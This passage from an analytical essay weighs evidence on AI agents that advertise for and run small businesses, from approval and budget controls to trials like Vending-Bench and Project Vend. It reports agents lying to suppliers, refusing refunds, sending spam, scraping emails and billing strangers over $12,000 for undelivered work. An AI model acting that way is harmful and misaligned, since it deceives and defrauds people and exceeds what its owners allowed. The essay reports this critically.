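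Because the agent will often be wrong, the owner needs a limit on what each mistake can cost. Adspirer lets customers set the largest budget change per run, the number of changes the agent may propose, and a list of campaigns it must never touch. The owner also needs a fixed monthly ceiling, because an agent that may raise a $20 daily budget by 20% each day can double it in four days.

Products differ more on whether a person must approve changes. Adspirer's agent holds every proposed change in a queue until the customer approves it. Amazon Ads also has advertisers review its agent's changes first. Supermetrics, which lets Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini manage campaigns, offers options ranging from no human approval to approval before a campaign goes live. The remaining human work can be modest. A six-person wine agency said that building a Google campaign in a chat had taken two hours instead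 of 14 (Rijo, 2026, *Supermetrics AI campaign tool gains ChatGPT Ads, its 7th ad platform*).

Requiring the owner's approval protects against obvious errors, such as a budget with an extra zero, but much less against bad inferences. A plumber who reads that version A is "outperforming" version B will probably agree to the change, but might not if the request added that A had brought in four customers and B two. Requiring approval for every change also conflicts with Runable's promise to relieve owners of the work, since they would still have to review each one.

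One solution is to make approval depend on how easily someone can reverse the change. Adspirer creates new campaigns as paused, and its software deletes nothing without explicit confirmation. An agent could be free to pause an ad whose link is broken but have to ask before raising a budget, because the owner can quickly restart an ad but can't recover money already spent. Pausing can still do harm, since a working ad brings in nobody while it is off.

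The owner also needs a log of changes. Spotify's *Building with AI* describes one that records each altered setting and who altered it. If the agent changes the headline, audience and budget in the same week, nobody can tell afterwards which change mattered. An agent that can read its own log can wait until the last change has had time to produce a result before making another. For a firm with six customers a month, that may mean leaving the campaign alone for most of the year.

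## Evidence on agents and training in small businesses

No one has published a trial that tests whether Runable's agent brings in customers by comparing business owners who use it with similar owners who don't. SiliconANGLE's report on the funding round doesn't name any Runable customers.

Independent opinions are scarce too. Findstack had no user reviews of Runable on 3 September 2026, a week after the company announced that it had 1.5 million users. Findstack itself calls Runable "a good-value generalist", but the site earns money by sending visitors to software companies, and its disclaimer describes research "curated" from other sources, not a test. The page also lists access for programmers as a feature and later lists the lack of it as a drawback.

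Two of its complaints are still believable, though neither is about advertising. Owners can't tell how many credits a job will use until they have run it, and somebody still has to check the results for design and accuracy. Runable tells customers that a failed job should not use credits, and asks anyone who loses credits that way to contact it on the chat service Discord.

Runable could run the missing trial itself. It could give the advertising functions to a random half of the owners who ask for them, make the other half wait three months, and compare sales. The groups would have to be large, because sales vary enormously from one small firm to another. If the standard deviation of sales is *s* times the average, and the agent raises sales by a share *d*, each group needs about

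*n* = 15.7 × (*s* / *d*)²

firms for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *s* = 1, an increase of 10% takes 1,570 firms in each group, and an increase of 5% takes 6,280. Few academic researchers can recruit that many, but 12,560 firms is less than 1% of the users Runable reports.

### Is software still hard to make?

Kumar's claim that building software is no longer the hard part has better support, though the evidence comes from professional programmers rather than Runable's customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

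Developers who used every kind of tool, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that other people can use).

People might adopt an AI tool when they are about to be busy anyway, which would exaggerate its effect. To check, the researchers looked at developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. Their activity jumped, then returned to normal within weeks, while the increase among users of AI tools lasted all 30 weeks of the study.

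Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between commits and releases by bottlenecks. Somebody has to review, test and release the code, and AI has not speeded up those stages as much as the writing. In their model, if one stage passes on *A* times as much material as before and people at the next stage work no harder, that stage's output is multiplied by

*G* = 1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)

In the researchers' model, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%. Ten times as much code raises it by 59%, and so would an unlimited supply. The researchers set the model's constants by fitting it to the effects of an early autocomplete tool, and they call the model highly stylized, so the existence of a ceiling matters more than its exact level. They also found signs that newer agents help with the later stages directly.

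A company might move its programmers to the later stages. Demirer suggested something like this to Eastwood in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*. A two-person cleaning firm has nobody to move, which is a reasonable argument for an agent that keeps working after the website is finished.

The researchers also found that developers were releasing 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from the number of ratings, did not rise. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Developers also released more Android apps and Chrome extensions, without a rise in total downloads.

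Kumar could cite these figures, but only one of two possible explanations for them supports Runable's case. The new apps may be good but nobody can find them, which would fit Kumar's argument that finding customers is the harder part of the job. Or many of the apps may be bad, in which case making software that people want is still hard, and paying to advertise it would waste the owner's money. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and they add that people may need more time to discover new apps.

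A business can succeed even if its app is unpopular. A fitness studio's booking site needs a few hundred local users and doesn't have to be in the App Store, and a scheduling tool that two cleaners use every day can be worth having even if nobody else uses it. The study has no data on software that companies make for themselves.

Less experienced people may gain more from agents. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, compared with 62% among the most active quarter. An owner who can't write code may gain even more, but these developers knew enough to notice a broken program, and many owners would not.

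### Agents that run shops

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has the longest record of how well agents do commercial work. In its first test, an agent ran a simulated vending machine and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that failed after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule, and the agents rarely recovered.

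Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which is harder. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent starts with $500, runs the machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its bank balance at the end. The table gives scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026, and the profit after subtracting the starting $500 and the cost of running the model.

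| Model | Final balance | Cost of the model | Profit after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

Models have improved quickly. Grok 4.3 finished its year with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. The results also support Runable's freedom to choose models, because GPT-6 Sol made nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra at an eighth of the price.

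Some of the money came from lying. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests. Astra, which made the most money, never lied, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. But a bank balance after one year leaves out most of the harm that a bad reputation would do to a plumber who depends on recommendations.

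Vending-Bench is a weak test of Runable's plan because the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit its vending machine. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price, which can put customers off if the agent sets it too high.

In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and gave employees a 25% discount although nearly all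 its customers were employees.

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran it with better tools, including a customer database and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either.

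Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they tended to make the same mistakes. This is another reason for Runable to enforce advertising budgets with ordinary software.

People still had to deliver goods, approve purchases and step in when the agents ran into problems. In one case the agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee stopped them. A cleaning firm would give an agent more chances to make expensive mistakes. The firm has to quote for houses that differ in size and dirtiness, schedule jobs around travel and sick days, and decide what to do when a customer complains about a scratched table.

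The Remote Labor Index is a closer test of what a consultancy sells, which is finished work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compared each agent's work with what a professional had delivered and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved so much in the year since that this figure is useful mainly as a starting point. The index also leaves out much of a consultant's job, because every project begins with a written brief, and consultants often have to work out what the client needs before anyone can write one.

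Andon Labs has since moved on to full-sized businesses. According to Fortune (2026), an agent makes the decisions and people do the physical work. At the company's café, the agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the company's shop, Andon Market, began with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Its agent also hired staff, but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

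The two businesses appear to have done very differently. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks of a café in Stockholm. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local reporter's account of a September visit, has "No Customers" in its headline. The difference may have little to do with the agents. People on a city street often already want coffee, while a gift shop has to give them a reason to come in. An AI-run café is also a novelty in its first two weeks.

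### Agents that have to find customers

Three recent experiments come closer to what Runable promises, because the agents had to find buyers for themselves. Their results are much worse.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent had $350, an email account, full control of a computer, and 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible. It made several sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. This is a small illustration of Kumar's point, since the agent could improve the software but not sell it.

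Bottleneck Labs then repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). Their combined revenue was again zero, and they sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them so aggressively that one complained in public. Email companies blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 through Stripe for work it never did. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

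An instruction to make as much money as possible encourages this kind of behavior, and Runable presumably gives its agent stricter instructions. But the agents in the experiment got into trouble with cold email, which Runable's agent also sends for owners who may not read every message. The experiment also cost about $2,800 in inference, or $133 a day per agent, while a Runable subscription cost $20 a month in August.

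Andon Labs ran a stricter version at the start of December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each founded five businesses, with $1,000 for each one and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and Stripe payments, and could buy advertisements. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The table totals the results for the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

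| Model | Sales from five businesses | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Every business lost money. The ranking is by profit, so Astra won without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. Faisal put Astra's advertising at $65 per business. An owner who wants customers would be more interested in Fable's 11 sales, though Fable lost an average of $92 on each. Its two best businesses, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made four sales each, and its worst, Same Day Funeral Programs, lost $503 on two sales.

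These agents were among the strongest available and had more freedom than Runable is likely to give its own, but they found only 12 customers between them. The same models can build a working shop with a checkout in an afternoon, yet may fail to attract a single buyer to it. This evidence supports Kumar's second premise, that finding customers is harder than making things, better than the third, that an agent can find customers well.

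However, results from only 77 hours are limited evidence. Advertising platforms need time to learn who responds to an ad, and a new website has no reviews. None of the three experiments included a comparison group of people with the same money and deadline, and many human founders would also have sold nothing by the third day. The models also invented the businesses, with no proof that anyone wanted them. People in Columbus already need plumbers, so an agent that advertises a real plumber has an easier job.

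An owner can also supply what these agents lacked, such as knowledge of the customers and their complaints, so how much an agent helps may depend on the owner.

### What AI advice did for owners in Kenya

The best evidence on that point comes from a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned owners to receive either a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions on WhatsApp or a standard business guide.

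On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off than similar owners without the adviser.

By the formula above, with 320 firms in each group and *s* = 1, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 22% or more, although using each firm's earlier sales as a baseline lowers that threshold. The finding of "no detectable difference" therefore doesn't rule out a modest average gain. The results for stronger and weaker businesses are less certain still, since each comes from about half the firms.

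The split likely arose because the weaker owners picked different suggestions and carried them out differently. They do not seem to have asked worse questions or received worse answers. For example, an adviser might tell a cleaner to consider lower prices, more advertising or a move into office work. Lower prices might fill empty days for one business but ruin another that is already fully booked. This is worrying for Runable because a chatbot that knows only what the owner has typed may not be able to tell the two businesses apart.

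Unlike the Kenyan adviser, Runable's agent does the work as well as suggesting it. This should help an owner who knows what to do but never has time to do it. It is less help to an owner who chooses badly, and might make things worse, since an agent can spend $600 on the wrong offer before the owner reconsiders. GPT-4 is also an old model. A current one would give better advice and could read the owner's accounts, but the owner would still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

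### Can a course help?

Runable plans to expand Runable Academy, a free course that teaches owners how to build and grow a business. In its statement, as Rediff reported it, the company didn't say what the lessons cover, how long they take or how many people have finished them. It also hasn't published results for owners who took the course.

*Small Business Training to Improve Management Practices in Developing Countries* (McKenzie, 2021) combined the results of randomized trials of other business courses and found that training raised sales by about 5% and profits by about 10% on average. For a cleaning company with monthly sales of $5,000 and a profit of $1,500, that would be another $250 in sales and $150 in profit a month. Most of the individual trials were too small to detect gains of this size. Many found no significant effect, which led some people to conclude that training doesn't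 work.

An extra $150 a month is a very good return on a free course. But those owners were mostly taught in a classroom, and they lived in developing countries, where many had never had business training. Online courses are much easier to abandon, and an owner in Britain or Japan may already know the basics.

The effect of training depends on what it teaches. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017) compared two kinds of training among 1,500 small businesses in Togo. Conventional lessons in subjects such as accounting and marketing led to an estimated profit increase of about 11%, which was not statistically significant. Lessons in personal initiative, which taught owners to look for opportunities, set goals and keep going after setbacks, raised profits by about 30%.

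Anderson, Chandy and Zia (2018), in *Pathways to Profits*, randomly offered 852 South African firms training in marketing, training in finance or no training. Both courses raised profits, marketing by increasing sales and finance by cutting costs. Marketing training helped most when the owner had little exposure to other kinds of business. This is encouraging for the Academy, because those owners probably also find it hardest to judge an agent's suggestions.

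There is less evidence on training people to use AI in a business. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran a field experiment with 515 start-ups, described in *Mapping AI into Production*, and taught some of them how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. The start-ups that received this training found 44% more uses for AI and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The effect is so large that the experiment needs repeating, and founders of ambitious start-ups are very different from a couple who clean offices. Still, the result suggests that access to AI is not enough, and that examples of how to use it can help a lot.

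A good course could therefore help the owners who lost out in Kenya, since they seem to have had trouble choosing among suggestions, not getting them. It would have to teach judgment rather than how to write better requests to the agent. An owner needs to know roughly what a new customer is worth, how many more jobs the business can take on, and when six sales are too few to prove anything.

None of these trials tested a course and an AI agent together on struggling small firms. Runable could do so by randomly assigning new users to get the advertising agent, the course, both or neither. If weaker businesses gained from the agent only when their owners had also taken the course, the Academy would be essential to the product.

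Runable also has a conflict of interest as a teacher. A plumber who is booked for the next two months should probably raise prices and stop advertising, but a company that sells an advertising agent has little reason to teach that.
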